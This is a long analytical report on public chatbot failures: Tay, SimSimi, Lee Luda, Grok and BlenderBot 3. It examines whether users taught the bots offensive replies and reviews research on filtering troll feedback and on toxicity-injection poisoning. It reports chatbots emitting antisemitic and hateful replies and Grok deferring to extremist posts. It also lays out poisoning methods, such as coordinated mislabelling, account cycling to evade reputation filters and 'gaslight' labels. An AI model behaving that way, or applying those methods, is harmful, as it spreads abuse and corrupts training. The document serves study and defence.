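### What XiaoIce suggests about Tay

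Microsoft hasn't published Tay's design, so the closest substitute is the XiaoIce paper. It is indirect evidence because it doesn't discuss Tay and describes XiaoIce as it was in 2018, two years after Tay. Microsoft could also have changed a lot for Tay, the American version.

The paper's history of XiaoIce suggests what Microsoft had available in March 2016. XiaoIce's chat system first used models that retrieved saved replies, and a model that composed its own sentences is listed among the main new features only in August 2017. If Tay used the older method, most of the replies users hadn't dictated were whole sentences that somebody had once written. The line about Gervais would then be a stranger's joke or insult that Microsoft's filters had missed, and Thomas would be wrong about the sentence pattern. The dates aren't conclusive, because the history lists only the most important features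 of each version and the paper cites a 2016 pilot study of a sentence-composing model. Microsoft may have tried such a model in Tay before adding one to XiaoIce.

If Tay, like XiaoIce, chose at random among stored sentences that were good matches, that would also explain why it contradicted itself about Caitlyn Jenner. Sentences from thousands of people will include both admiration and abuse for any celebrity, and the same user can receive one after the other. Tay's answers should have been more consistent if users had taught it a single opinion of her.

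The paper also gives the learning account some support. XiaoIce saved its conversations from its launch in 2014. By May 2018 it had more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies, and 70% of its responses came from those past conversations. So a chatbot closely related to Tay did learn from its users on a large scale. But each pair had to fit XiaoIce's personality and pass the content filter before it could be reused. The paper doesn't say how long this took, and nothing in it suggests that one user's message would reach another within hours.

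Even if Tay saved conversations immediately and without any filter, dictation would have been a poor way to teach it. If a user dictated an insult, the software would save the insult as both the message and the reply. In a store like XiaoIce's, this pair would come up mainly for people who had just typed something very like the insult, and someone who asked about the weather would be unlikely to see it. A more effective troll would have waited for Tay to ask an ordinary question and answered with abuse, hoping Tay would save it as a suitable answer. The problem with dictation may explain why Thomas's withdrawn claim failed, if Tay stored its conversations as XiaoIce did.

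An unverified, anonymous comment under Thomas's first post supports the view that Tay worked by retrieval. The commenter claimed to have worked on Tay at Microsoft Research in its fairly early stages, to have left over the direction of the project, and to know that Tay was a search engine and not AI at all. Thomas asked whether Tay had used ALICE, but the page shows no answer. A well-informed outsider could have guessed from XiaoIce that Tay was a search engine. Even if the comment is genuine, it doesn't rule out learning, because the commenter compared Tay to Google after a "googlebomb", in which people manipulate a search engine into showing other users an offensive result.

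### A small bot that did learn

Thomas did not deny that trolls could teach a chatbot to be racist. He quoted a developer on the forum Hacker News whose own bot "went casually racist about a day or two after activating it". The developer used the logs to trace the bot's hostility towards Asians to one particularly vitriolic user. He left the bot running to see whether it would recover. After a few months of other conversation it was much less racist, but it still occasionally said something offensive.

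This is a single unverified anecdote about a bot that had just begun to collect text, so one talkative user could have supplied a large share of its text. Tay, by contrast, started with Microsoft's public data. But the developer had a log connecting one person's messages to what the bot later said, and no published account of Tay contains comparable evidence.

### How the learning story lasted

The claim that Tay learned its offensive tweets began with Microsoft's own description of the product. The day after the launch, Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, correctly explained the repeat command. He then quoted a developer's version of the promise that Tay would get smarter with use, and concluded from this promotional claim that Tay must also have drawn on racist remarks when it answered other people. Snopes wrote that the episode had proved beyond doubt that Tay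 could learn something, and followed this with Microsoft's first statement, which also mentioned learning. Microsoft had good reason to describe the failure this way, since it had advertised Tay's ability to learn.

Later writers stated the inference as a fact about the software. Rivas and colleagues state that Tay "would not only parrot the phrase but also 'learn' it" and add it to its vocabulary, the claim Thomas had withdrawn four years earlier. They cite no tweet in which this happened. They also say that Tay's model trained itself on every new conversation, but they cite the study of how Twitter users saw Tay, which didn't examine the software. They say both that Tay had no filter on what it should learn and that Microsoft had put in a lot of filtering. Both could be true if the filters applied only to Tay's output, but they give no evidence of where the filters were applied.

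### Records that would settle it

Microsoft could probably have answered the question in 2016. A complete log of Tay's tweets, including the deleted ones and the messages they answered, would show what share users dictated. The times of the offensive tweets alone would help. The repeat command was public for a little over a quarter of the sixteen hours Tay was online, so if far more than a quarter of the offensive tweets fell in that period, users probably dictated most of them.

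For the rest, the most useful record would be the source of each reply. If Tay retrieved saved sentences, each reply came from a particular entry, and the date that entry was added would show whether it belonged to the original data or came from something a user said on 23 March. Releasing the original data would also help, though New America warns that this could expose the people who wrote it. Hammond wanted Tay to name its source publicly whenever it used a newly learned "fact". He meant this to shame the bullies, but it would also have shown which tweets Tay had learned from them. The conversations may no longer exist, because Microsoft's privacy notice gave a retention period of up to a year.

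Failing that, a copy of Tay from before the launch and another from the moment of shutdown would be enough. An experimenter could ask both copies the same questions, repeating each question many times in case Tay chose its replies at random, and compare how often each copy gave an offensive answer. If the earlier copy said the Holocaust was made up as often as the later one did, Twitter users had not taught Tay to say it.

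## SimSimi, Lee Luda and Grok: three comparison cases

Nobody outside Microsoft can say how much Tay learned from its users. The causes of three other chatbots' public failures are easier to establish. SimSimi's users taught it insults directly. Lee Luda's worst replies probably came from private messages that its developer had collected through other apps. Grok's developer blamed a change to the software around the model, though some of the evidence doesn't fit that account.

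### SimSimi

SimSimi, a chatbot from South Korea, was the most downloaded app in Ireland in late March 2017, according to The Irish Times' *SimSimi app linked to bullying suspends access to Irish users*. It replied with stored responses that its users had written. The company says on Apple's App Store that tens of millions of people have manually taught SimSimi every word it says.

Users taught SimSimi by entering a word, phrase or question and then the answer it should get. According to IBTimes UK's *What is SimSimi?*, the app displayed that answer when someone else entered the same words. Nobody appears to have timed how long a new answer took to become available, but a person quoted by The Journal, an Irish news site, said that everybody would see the reply "as soon as they mention your name". This suggests that SimSimi added replies immediately and that nobody at the company read them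 first, which would make this online learning.

The same person pointed out that users could teach SimSimi a reply when it didn't recognise a phrase, such as somebody's name. This made private individuals the easiest targets. The name of a 13-year-old in a small Irish town had probably never come up before, so the first classmate to enter it could decide what SimSimi said about her, whereas an insult taught as a reply to "hello" presumably competed with many other replies. The girl and others at her school were the people most likely to type her name afterwards.

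Pupils did use the app this way, and victims who typed in their own names got abusive replies, according to BBC's *Anti-bullying campaigners call for a ban on chatbot app SimSimi*. SimSimi didn't require an account, as Newstalk's *SimSimi* (2017) noted, so a victim couldn't tell who had written an insult, and the company presumably had little information to identify anyone it wanted to ban. In The Journal's *What is SimSimi and how has it been used* (2017), one mother described finding "vile, disgusting comments" about her daughter. The company had told her it would take 15 days to deal with her request, though a bully could probably teach the app a new insult in under a minute.

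Schools had been writing to parents for days or weeks before the company behind SimSimi acted. The company did not respond to press enquiries on Sunday 26 March. On Tuesday morning, Newstalk reported that school principals were warning parents about the app. On Wednesday 29 March, the app showed Irish users the message "I do not talk in Ireland for a while", and by 5:19 pm Newstalk's *Controversial app SimSimi has been taken offline in Ireland* (2017) had reported the shutdown.

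The suspension applied only to the Republic. Children in Northern Ireland could still download the app, according to BBC's *SimSimi*, and schools and police there issued their own warnings. Liam Hackett of the anti-bullying campaign Ditch the Label thought the company had a duty to suspend the service for all young people. SimSimi also withdrew from Brazil, in 2018. The App Store page listing tens of millions of teachers is for an edition called SimSimi Brazil 18, which is rated for ages 17 and over, so the company seems to have continued to let users teach the chatbot while trying to exclude children.

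SimSimi also had a setting called the Name Protect Tool, according to Webwise, an Irish internet safety service. A user could enter a name there to stop everyone else from teaching SimSimi a reply to it. Victims had to know about the app and open its settings to protect themselves. Blocking new replies wouldn't by itself delete old ones, and a bully could presumably have got round the block with a nickname or a misspelling. If the company had refused all taught replies to personal names, it would have protected children who had never heard of SimSimi.

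SimSimi is a clear case of corruption, because what one user added to the response store changed what other people read, probably within seconds. The company took at least three days to suspend the app after the press contacted it, and neither the suspension nor the name setting changed how teaching worked. The software had worked as designed. Sinders argued that Tay had a design flaw because users could teach it to be racist, and her criticism applies more strongly to an app that invited users to teach it.

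Cleverbot, which has answered people with earlier users' words since 1997, has had no comparable shutdown. Its users couldn't assign a reply to a phrase, so a troll had to say something offensive in conversation and hope that Cleverbot would later repeat it to someone else. Cleverbot stored so many lines that a planted one might not appear for a long time, which would have delayed and diluted a troll's influence. The bot also talked to each visitor separately, so only one person saw an offensive reply unless that person shared it. It isn't clear whether Cleverbot's makers also held new lines back for a while or screened them for abuse.

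### Lee Luda

Lee Luda was a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. ScatterLab, a South Korean startup, launched it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 and took it offline on 11 January 2021, according to Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021). By then it had more than 750,000 users. A later interview with the company, *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (채, 2021), dates the suspension to 12 January. Yonhap's date is more likely to be right because its report was published on 13 January, though ScatterLab may have closed the service in stages.

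The press compared Luda to Tay, and The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021) said that Luda had been "taught hate speech". It also reports that ScatterLab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, rejected the comparison. In a blog post on 8 January, he wrote that Luda would not "immediately apply the conversation with the users to its learning system". ScatterLab would instead give it learning signals gradually, to teach it what was acceptable. The company planned to use the hostile conversations as training material and to apply the first results by the end of March.

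Kim had an obvious interest in distancing Luda from Tay, but the findings of South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, support him. According to the summary in Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* (2021), ScatterLab trained its model on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users of KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. Luda selected its replies from a store of about 100 million KakaoTalk messages written by women in their twenties. ScatterLab had obtained the messages through two of its other apps, Text At and Science of Love, the second of which analysed a couple's messages to estimate their affection for each other.

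Luda's own conversations took place on Facebook Messenger, so they weren't part of either collection. ScatterLab also took Luda offline more than two months before its own deadline for the first results of training on hostile chats. Unless the company did something that neither it nor the commission described, no user taught Luda anything that reached another user. A user's messages could still affect Luda's next reply to that user, because its replies were chosen to fit the conversation.

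The most quoted of Luda's offensive replies was about lesbians. "I really hate them, they look disgusting," it wrote, and added that it was creepy. If Luda took this from its response store, a young woman had once sent those words to somebody. She may have meant lesbians, but the sentence doesn't identify "they". If she was writing about cockroaches, for example, the message was harmless until Luda matched it to the wrong subject. Tay's reply of "I do indeed" when someone asked whether it supported genocide is ambiguous in the same way. ScatterLab was in a better position to resolve the ambiguity because it could have looked for the original message. It says it has since erased the database, so outsiders can't check.

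Other users tried to provoke Luda into misbehaving. Members of message boards posted screenshots of sexual conversations with it, some under titles such as "How to make Luda a sex slave". Kim said he had expected this because people had behaved similarly towards the company's earlier services. The exchanges embarrassed ScatterLab and upset people who saw the screenshots, but they didn't change what Luda said to anyone else.

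ScatterLab had tried to prepare for such users. It tested Luda with about 2,000 people for about six months, picked out biased and violent keywords from their conversations, and banned Luda from using them. Kim later said that 820,000 people talked to Luda after the launch. He told Chae that a list of words from 2,000 people had been insufficient.

Suppose one person in 10,000 will think of a particular way to draw out a hateful reply. The chance that none of 2,000 testers thinks of it is about 82%, so the developer will probably miss the problem. Among 820,000 users, about 80 will find it, and only one of them has to post a screenshot. A larger pilot would have helped, but paying a few people to attack the chatbot would have been cheaper. If the remark about lesbians is typical, keywords were also the wrong thing to collect, because the remark contains no slur.

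Critics in South Korea mostly blamed the company. Lee Jae-woong, a former chief executive of the car-sharing firm Socar, wrote that ScatterLab was responsible, not the users who had exploited its chatbot. A critic quoted in Asia Economy's *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues* wanted the service to resume only once it had passed minimum tests for discrimination and hate, a demand that made sense whether or not Luda learned from its users.

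The regulator instead fined ScatterLab for eight violations of privacy law, imposing a total of 103.3 million won (about $92,900) on 28 April 2021. It was the first time the regulator had punished an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information. ScatterLab had relied on a clause about "new service development" in the terms of its two apps. The regulator ruled that users could not have anticipated from this phrase that their messages would go into a chatbot, so they had not consented to it by logging in.

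The commission also found that the company had left names, phone numbers and addresses unencrypted in the training messages. Jo (2021), in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, lists further violations. ScatterLab had processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent, collected data from children under 14 without asking their guardians, and kept the data of people who had closed their accounts. It had also posted 1,431 KakaoTalk messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with 22 first names and 34 locations still in them.

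Kim gave a more favourable account of the privacy problem. He told 채 that ScatterLab had removed all letters and numbers from the database so that Luda couldn't leak anyone's details, and that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were "either manipulated or mosaics". He may have meant the response store, whereas the commission's finding about names and addresses concerned the training data. But the company had admitted in January that its filter had missed some names. Users also sued, and on 12 June 2025 a Seoul court awarded them damages of up to 400,000 won each. The court rejected the company's argument that training a chatbot was scientific research and so exempt from the consent rules. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the judgment as under appeal.

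ScatterLab could not fix Luda by rolling it back, because the problem was in its original data. Koo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that on 15 January, four days after the suspension, the company said it would discard the entire database and the conversation model once the official investigations were over. It then asked users of Science of Love for their consent again and started to rebuild. Kim said that three people judged whether each item of data was discriminatory. He acknowledged that this was hard, since a sentence such as "I don't like that person" can be innocent or hateful depending on the context.

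ScatterLab released Luda 2.0 on its own platform on 27 October 2022. Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* explains that the chatbot used a new model that composed its own sentences, and that ScatterLab blocked it from using sentences written by people. The company also pseudonymised the personal information in its training data. To deal with provocation, it added a model to detect abusive users and a system to penalise them.

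Composing new sentences deals with the privacy complaint better than with the offensive replies. ScatterLab could have deleted the line about lesbians from the old response store, but a model that writes its own sentences has no stored line to delete, so the developer has to test what it produces. ScatterLab checked a random sample of replies and judged 99.56% of them safe, above the 99% target, which leaves 44 unsafe replies in every 10,000. Lee mentions users who had more than 300 conversations with Luda on their first day, which presumably means exchanges of messages. If unsafe replies were spread evenly, such a user could expect to see at least one that day.

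Luda therefore failed because of its stored responses, without any live learning. ScatterLab switched it off on its twentieth day online, months before users' conversations would have affected it. The replacement came 21 months later.

### Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X, formerly Twitter, where it replies to people in public. In July 2025 it praised Hitler, repeated conspiracy theories and used antisemitic tropes in its replies, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

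xAI apologised on Saturday 12 July and gave a more specific explanation than Microsoft ever gave for Tay. At about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July, it had updated some code that ran before the model in Grok's system on X. The update accidentally included a set of old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. Grok became susceptible to what people had written on X, "including when such posts contained extremist views". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account's replies. The company said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

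Sixteen hours after 11 pm on Monday in California is 3 pm on Tuesday, or 6 pm on the east coast, which is consistent with Storyboard18's report that xAI froze the account on Tuesday evening. About three hours later, Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) carried the company's first statement.

On this account, a change in Grok's instructions altered how it treated the posts in its context. Grok learned nothing from its users that day, since its weights stayed the same, and the extremist posts had been on X all along. If somebody writes an antisemitic post and another person asks Grok about it, the model might treat the post as a claim to check under one set of instructions and as an opinion to go along with under another. In the second case, the author of the post influences what a stranger reads, as a bully could on SimSimi, but this influence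 ends when the developer corrects the instructions.

The code update may not have been the whole cause. Over the weekend of 4 July, before the update, xAI changed Grok's published instructions to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports this change and concludes that Grok's instructions, its training and the material it draws on probably all played a part. Musk had announced on 4 July that Grok had improved "significantly" and that users would notice a difference. Because xAI changed Grok more than once within a few days, it is hard to attribute the failure to any single change.

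Musk's own comments also differ from xAI's explanation. On 9 July he said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put more of the blame on people who had manipulated it. Both explanations could be true, because instructions that made Grok defer to posts on X could also have made it defer to the person asking. His post of 12 July, the day of the apology, is harder to reconcile with xAI's account. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes him as saying he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

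If Musk meant the failure of 8 July, he contradicted his company, which had said the model wasn't responsible. He may instead have meant the wider difficulty he had just complained about, of avoiding both a left-wing caricature and "mechahitler", the name Grok had given itself. Even then, his complaint suggests that the model had already picked up a tendency towards such answers in training, and that the old instructions brought it out. xAI had also said in its first statement, on Tuesday, that it was able to "quickly identify and update the model".

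When xAI froze Grok's account on X, it left the chatbot available in private conversations. This slightly favours xAI, since a company that believed the model itself was broken would have had a reason to switch off both. But public posts did far more damage to xAI's reputation than private conversations, so the company may just have dealt with the public posts first.

The times of the posts would be better evidence. If Grok was already posting antisemitic replies before 11 pm on 7 July, the update can't have caused those. If the replies began only afterwards, xAI's account is much more likely, though the new line about political incorrectness could still have made them worse. xAI could also show the same posts to the same model with the old instructions, with the line added in early July, with both and with neither, and count the antisemitic answers. This would be easier than the equivalent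 test for Tay, because xAI would only have to change some text, not recover a lost copy of the chatbot.

To fix the fault, xAI removed the old code, restructured the system around Grok and published the new system prompt on GitHub. Publishing the prompt has limited benefit, since xAI had made Grok's instructions public before the incident, and this apparently didn't alert anyone to the old instructions that the update restored. In its first statement, xAI had said it was deleting the offensive posts and had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X. A check on finished replies works whatever the cause of the fault, so it would have been useful before 7 July.

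A post could affect Grok's reply within seconds, and xAI took about sixteen hours to stop the replies, as long as Tay had lasted in 2016. The repair was quick because nobody had to retrain a model. But testing only new versions of the model before release would have missed the fault, because, according to xAI, the model hadn't changed. To catch it, xAI would have had to test the whole system, including its code and instructions, after every update to any part.

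## BlenderBot 3: learning from the public with troll filtering

On 5 August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website and invited visitors to help improve it. Meta planned to save users' conversations and votes, filter out trolls' contributions, and retrain the model later in large batches, whereas SimSimi's users could change that chatbot's answers within seconds.

### What Meta collected

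The largest version of BlenderBot 3 had 175 billion weights. Meta trained it on text from the internet and then on dialogues, many of them written by crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online. The chatbot could also search the web and keep notes on the person it was talking to.

Only adults in the United States could use the website, and they had to accept that Meta might release their conversations for research, with identifying details removed. They also had to promise not to provoke offensive replies on purpose, according to Meta AI (2022). Users could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data.

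Users could give any reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs down, a menu let them mark the reply as off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or bad in some other way. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Meta could therefore save the conversations, the votes with their reasons, and some written suggestions.

None of this changed the model's weights while people were using it. Shuster and colleagues expected some users to try to teach the chatbot misinformation or abuse, and admitted that their methods for detecting this would be imperfect. They wrote that nobody should deploy a retrained model before studying how safe it was.

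### Offensive replies within two days

BlenderBot 3 began giving embarrassing replies at once. On launch day a user tweeted that it had opinions about Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Information Age reported that it told one person Zuckerberg was "too creepy and manipulative". The journalist Jeff Horwitz posted a screenshot in which it appeared to say that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich", according to Fortune (2022). Thorbecke, in *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*, describes conversations in which it claimed to be human, claimed to have an Asian wife, and said Donald Trump was still president.

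Joelle Pineau, who ran fundamental AI research at Meta, replied on 8 August. She called the offensive replies painful to see but defended public demos as necessary for building better chatbots. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations. Users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 chatbot messages as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off topic.

The first of these percentages comes to about 286 messages. In a small trial before the launch, users flagged about 15 of the large model's 9,197 messages (0.16%) as rude or inappropriate. That is too few to tell whether the chatbot behaved better or worse after the press found it.

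Both figures also count only messages that users flagged. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, later had crowdworkers judge a sample of the chatbot's messages from August to November. The crowdworkers judged 1.1% inappropriate, about eleven times the share that users had flagged in the same period. At that rate, Pineau's 260,000 messages would have included nearly 2,900 inappropriate ones. The flags that users did make were often wrong too, since the crowdworkers thought 46% of the messages flagged as inappropriate were good.

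The faults almost certainly came from the system as Meta released it. The model's weights didn't change during those days, so nobody could have taught it a new opinion of Jews or Zuckerberg. Users could still have influenced it through the conversation or its saved notes. But Horwitz wrote alongside one screenshot, reproduced in The Media Leader's *Meta’s new AI chatbot spouts offensive speech*, that he had used a fresh browser and a brand new conversation, which makes an earlier user's influence unlikely.

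The Conversation attributes such replies to the internet text the model was trained on. Web search is another possible source, because the model tended to copy from search results, which could be wrong or out of date. The claim about Trump could have come from an old web page or old training text.

Meta knew before the launch that the model could give unsafe replies. When its researchers tested the large model without the safety filters, 1.1% of its replies to safe messages failed at least one of three automatic checks, as did 27.8% of its replies to unsafe messages written to trick a chatbot. The public version had a safety classifier (a program that sorts messages into safe and unsafe) and a list of forbidden words, and it changed the subject if either flagged a problem.

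### Helpers and trolls

Meta's researchers had also prepared for the next stage, when the model would learn from users' feedback. Ju and colleagues divided users into helpers, who give correct feedback, and trolls, who give wrong feedback out of malice or carelessness. They built a test called SafetyMix to compare ways of learning from feedback that comes from both groups.

SafetyMix trains a small classifier, not a chatbot, to recognise unsafe messages from the "safe" and "unsafe" labels its users supply. The messages came from a collection of 30,000 sentences written by crowdworkers, but the users were simulated. Each experiment used only 200 messages for training, from about 20 users with about ten messages each.

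In the main experiment, half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. The researchers chose the 50% share of trolls, and it isn't an estimate of how many trolls a real chatbot attracts. They then tested the classifier on 1,000 messages with correct labels.

The simplest filter checks each label separately. It splits the training data into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses that model to predict the labels in the part left out. It repeats this for every part, then deletes any label that differs from the prediction. A user-based filter makes the same predictions but counts the mismatches for each person and deletes everything from anyone with too many.

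The researchers also tried two compromises. One deletes all labels from the worst users, then suspicious labels from the remaining users. The other scores each label by combining its own plausibility with the average plausibility of that user's labels, and deletes labels with low scores.

| Filter | Error with helpers only | Error with 50% trolls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% |
| Delete suspicious labels | 5% | 19% |
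| Delete suspicious users | 6% | 23% |
| Delete suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 5% | 12% |
| Score each label partly by its author's record | 4% | 15% |
| Delete exactly the wrong labels | 4% | 8% |

Without a filter, trolls did a great deal of damage, given that random guessing would have an error of 50%. The best filter removed most of that damage and raised the error by only one percentage point when there were no trolls. The last row of the table shows the limit of what filtering could achieve, because it relies on knowing which labels are wrong.

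Ju and colleagues conclude that user-based methods work best, but this is true only of the two compromises, because deleting whole users worked less well than deleting single labels. The best filter caught 83% of the wrong labels, but only 54% of the labels it deleted were wrong. Each experiment had about 20 users and was repeated at most ten times, so the three-point difference between the two compromises may be due to chance.

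### Why a user's record helps

Suppose the model that checks the labels is right 80% of the time. A helper always labels correctly, so the model's label differs from the helper's 20% of the time. A troll gives the wrong label 80% of the time, so the model's label differs from the troll's 68% of the time (64% when only the model is right, plus 4% when only the troll is right). Deleting every label that differs from the model's would remove 80% of the wrong labels, but also 20% of the correct ones.

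Now suppose each user has supplied ten labels. A single disagreement may be the check's mistake, so the filter removes only users with five or more. A helper will average two disagreements and reach five only about 3% of the time, while a troll will average nearly seven and reach five about 94% of the time.

Filtering was harder in SafetyMix because the model that checked users' labels had learned from those same labels, many of which were wrong. If the check were right only 65% of the time, the same rule would remove about 25% of helpers and miss 18% of trolls. This may partly explain why deleting whole users worked poorly. Another reason, according to Ju and colleagues, is that deleting a troll also discards that user's correct labels.

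### Where the record fails

A new account has no record, so a troll who opens one after every two labels leaves the filter only two labels to judge each account by. With a check that is right 80% of the time, removing accounts with two disagreements would catch only 46% of the troll's accounts. Removing accounts with at least one disagreement would catch 90%, but it would also remove 36% of the helpers who had supplied just two labels.

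A coordinated group can corrupt the filter itself. Suppose 40 trolls label a new insult safe and 10 helpers label it unsafe. A model trained on those labels will probably learn to classify the insult as safe, and the filter will then penalize the helpers for disagreeing.

Ju and colleagues found a similar weakness with what they call gaslight trolls, who submit only subtly unsafe messages and label them all as safe. They considered this kind of troll realistic. Without a filter, the error was 21%. None of their methods lowered it, and every filter that deleted labels or users raised it, to between 28% and 38%. The researchers suggest that part of the problem was that no such messages were correctly labelled.

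People who are mostly sincere cause a different problem. Someone might label hundreds of messages carefully but always mark insults about one group as safe. The filter would keep this user because their overall record would look good, and that record could even help the bad labels pass. Suppose the filter gives equal weight to a label's own plausibility and its author's average. A bad label that scores 0.2, from a user who averages 0.9, would get 0.55 and pass a threshold of 0.5 that it would have failed on its own.

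The filter can also mistake a sincere user with unusual opinions for a troll, because it measures disagreement and can't detect malice. Honest people often disagree about chatbots' responses. In the trial before BlenderBot 3's launch, crowdworkers agreed with only 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes.

Ju and colleagues also tried the idea on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3, from 81 conversations. Crowdworkers judged which messages were poor, and the researchers checked how well an existing safety classifier could find them. The classifier did better when it also considered the same user's other messages. This supports the assumption that trolls tend to be repeat offenders, but the test was small and measured only whether the filter could find bad messages, not whether a chatbot trained on the rest would improve.

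### BlenderBot 3x

Meta retrained the chatbot on its conversations with the public and described the result, BlenderBot 3x, in June 2023. Xu and colleagues report that the demo had produced more than 353,000 conversations that users agreed to share, with over 155,000 pieces of feedback. Their experiments used the 227,637 conversations from the launch to 17 November 2022.

Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and 26% of conversations met this definition. Lowering the cutoff to 1% raises the share to 47%, so any estimate of how many users were trolls depends on the cutoff, which they acknowledge is relatively arbitrary.

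Publicity seems to have attracted much of the hostility. In the trial before the launch, for which Meta recruited users with a few advertisements, people were much less adversarial and talked much less about divisive politics or Meta. Even a well-run trial can miss hostile users, because they may not come until the chatbot is in the news.

Crowdworkers agreed with 92% of users' likes in ordinary conversations and 81% in adversarial ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was genuine. Discarding all of it would have wasted useful votes, including votes on how the chatbot handled abuse.

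Meta kept the hostile conversations and changed how the chatbot learned from them. It first trained a reward model to predict whether people would consider a reply good, then used it to grade the chatbot's past replies. Training made the good replies more likely and the bad ones less likely, so the chatbot could learn what not to say from an abusive conversation. For the final version, Meta also discarded replies graded as good if they came from conversations with users who had written unsafe messages.

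They also tested a cruder method, training the chatbot to imitate the public, on a version with 3 billion weights. Adding everything people had typed to the training text lowered the share of replies that the reward model rated as good from about 83% to 79%. Training on graded replies raised it to 90%, and a second round raised it to 94.5%. These figures overstate the benefit of graded training, because the same reward model graded both the training replies and the results. But the fall to 79% suggests that copying its users would have made BlenderBot 3 worse, even without an organised attack.

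Filtering out suspicious voters made only a small difference. A reward model trained on the public's votes was right 80.7% of the time, and removing users who disagreed too often with its predictions raised this to 82.0%. Crowdworkers' judgements were far more useful. Training on about 1,900 of these judgements gave 82.5% accuracy, slightly better than training on the filtered votes, which came from a collection of more than 94,000. The comparison somewhat favours the crowdworkers, since other crowdworkers had labelled the test examples.

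Learning from the graded replies also didn't make the small model safer. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers fixed this by replacing unsafe replies in the training data with polite attempts to change the subject. Using the same line every time made the model change the subject far too often, so they varied the wording and trained it not to use such lines in safe conversations. The share of safe replies then rose to 99.6%, with little loss in quality.

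Crowdworkers compared the full 175-billion-weight versions of BlenderBot 3 and its successor, BlenderBot 3x, on 213 conversations. They rated 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's replies as good and 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's. Inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. The gain is large, but the researchers had chosen conversations that were safe up to the reply being rated, so the result is weak evidence of how the full model would respond to a troll.

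Meta also tried the new model on the public website. In 957 conversations split between the old and new models, users liked 3.47% of the new model's replies, up from 2.12% for the old one, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%. Xu and colleagues did not train a second full model without the troll filter, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from filtering, and better grades from paid workers may account for most of it.

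BlenderBot 3x shows that a developer could learn from a public chatbot in 2022 and 2023 without an obvious repeat of Tay, but not that the defences would have withstood a determined attack on the training data. Later researchers tested such attacks on other chatbots.

### The end of the demo

It is unclear when the public demo closed. It was still in use when Meta tested BlenderBot 3x on it, and Meta doesn't appear to have announced an end date. The undated project page by Shuster and colleagues still links to the demo and lists the sharing of conversations as "coming next". Xu and colleagues did announce that release in 2023, and they hoped other researchers would use the conversations to build better chatbots and later public projects would share their data as openly.

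## Experiments on how much hostile input corrupts a chatbot

When a public chatbot goes wrong, outsiders rarely learn how much hostile input it received or how much of that input reached its training data. Researchers can control both in a laboratory by mixing a known number of hostile examples into the data.

### Retraining a chatbot on its own conversations

*A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu et al., 2023) studies what happens when a developer retrains a chatbot on its recent conversations and some of the users are hostile. The paper gives Tay as a real example of such an attack and cites Microsoft's apology, but the apology doesn't establish that Tay was retrained at all. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what could happen to a chatbot that learns this way than of what happened to Tay.

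The researchers used two small models. They built one, DD-BART, by training a language model with 140 million weights on everyday English dialogues. The other was a 400-million-weight version of BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot. Other chatbots played users and held 24,000 ten-turn conversations with each model. In a chosen share of these conversations, an automated attacker made a toxic remark on each of its turns. The researchers then trained each model to imitate a random half of the users' messages, and repeated the training five times with different halves.

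Each retrained model was tested on 1,000 harmless messages and 1,000 toxic ones, and a classifier counted the toxic replies. The table gives the results for an attacker whose remarks came from a chatbot trained on toxic Reddit comments.

| Hostile conversations | DD-BART, toxic replies to harmless messages | DD-BART, toxic replies to toxic messages | BlenderBot, toxic replies to harmless messages | BlenderBot, toxic replies to toxic messages |
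|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 20.7% | 1.1% | 17.2% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
| 20% | 12.2% | 52.9% | 5.6% | 34.2% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |
| 40% | 35.4% | 66.5% | 8.7% | 42.9% |

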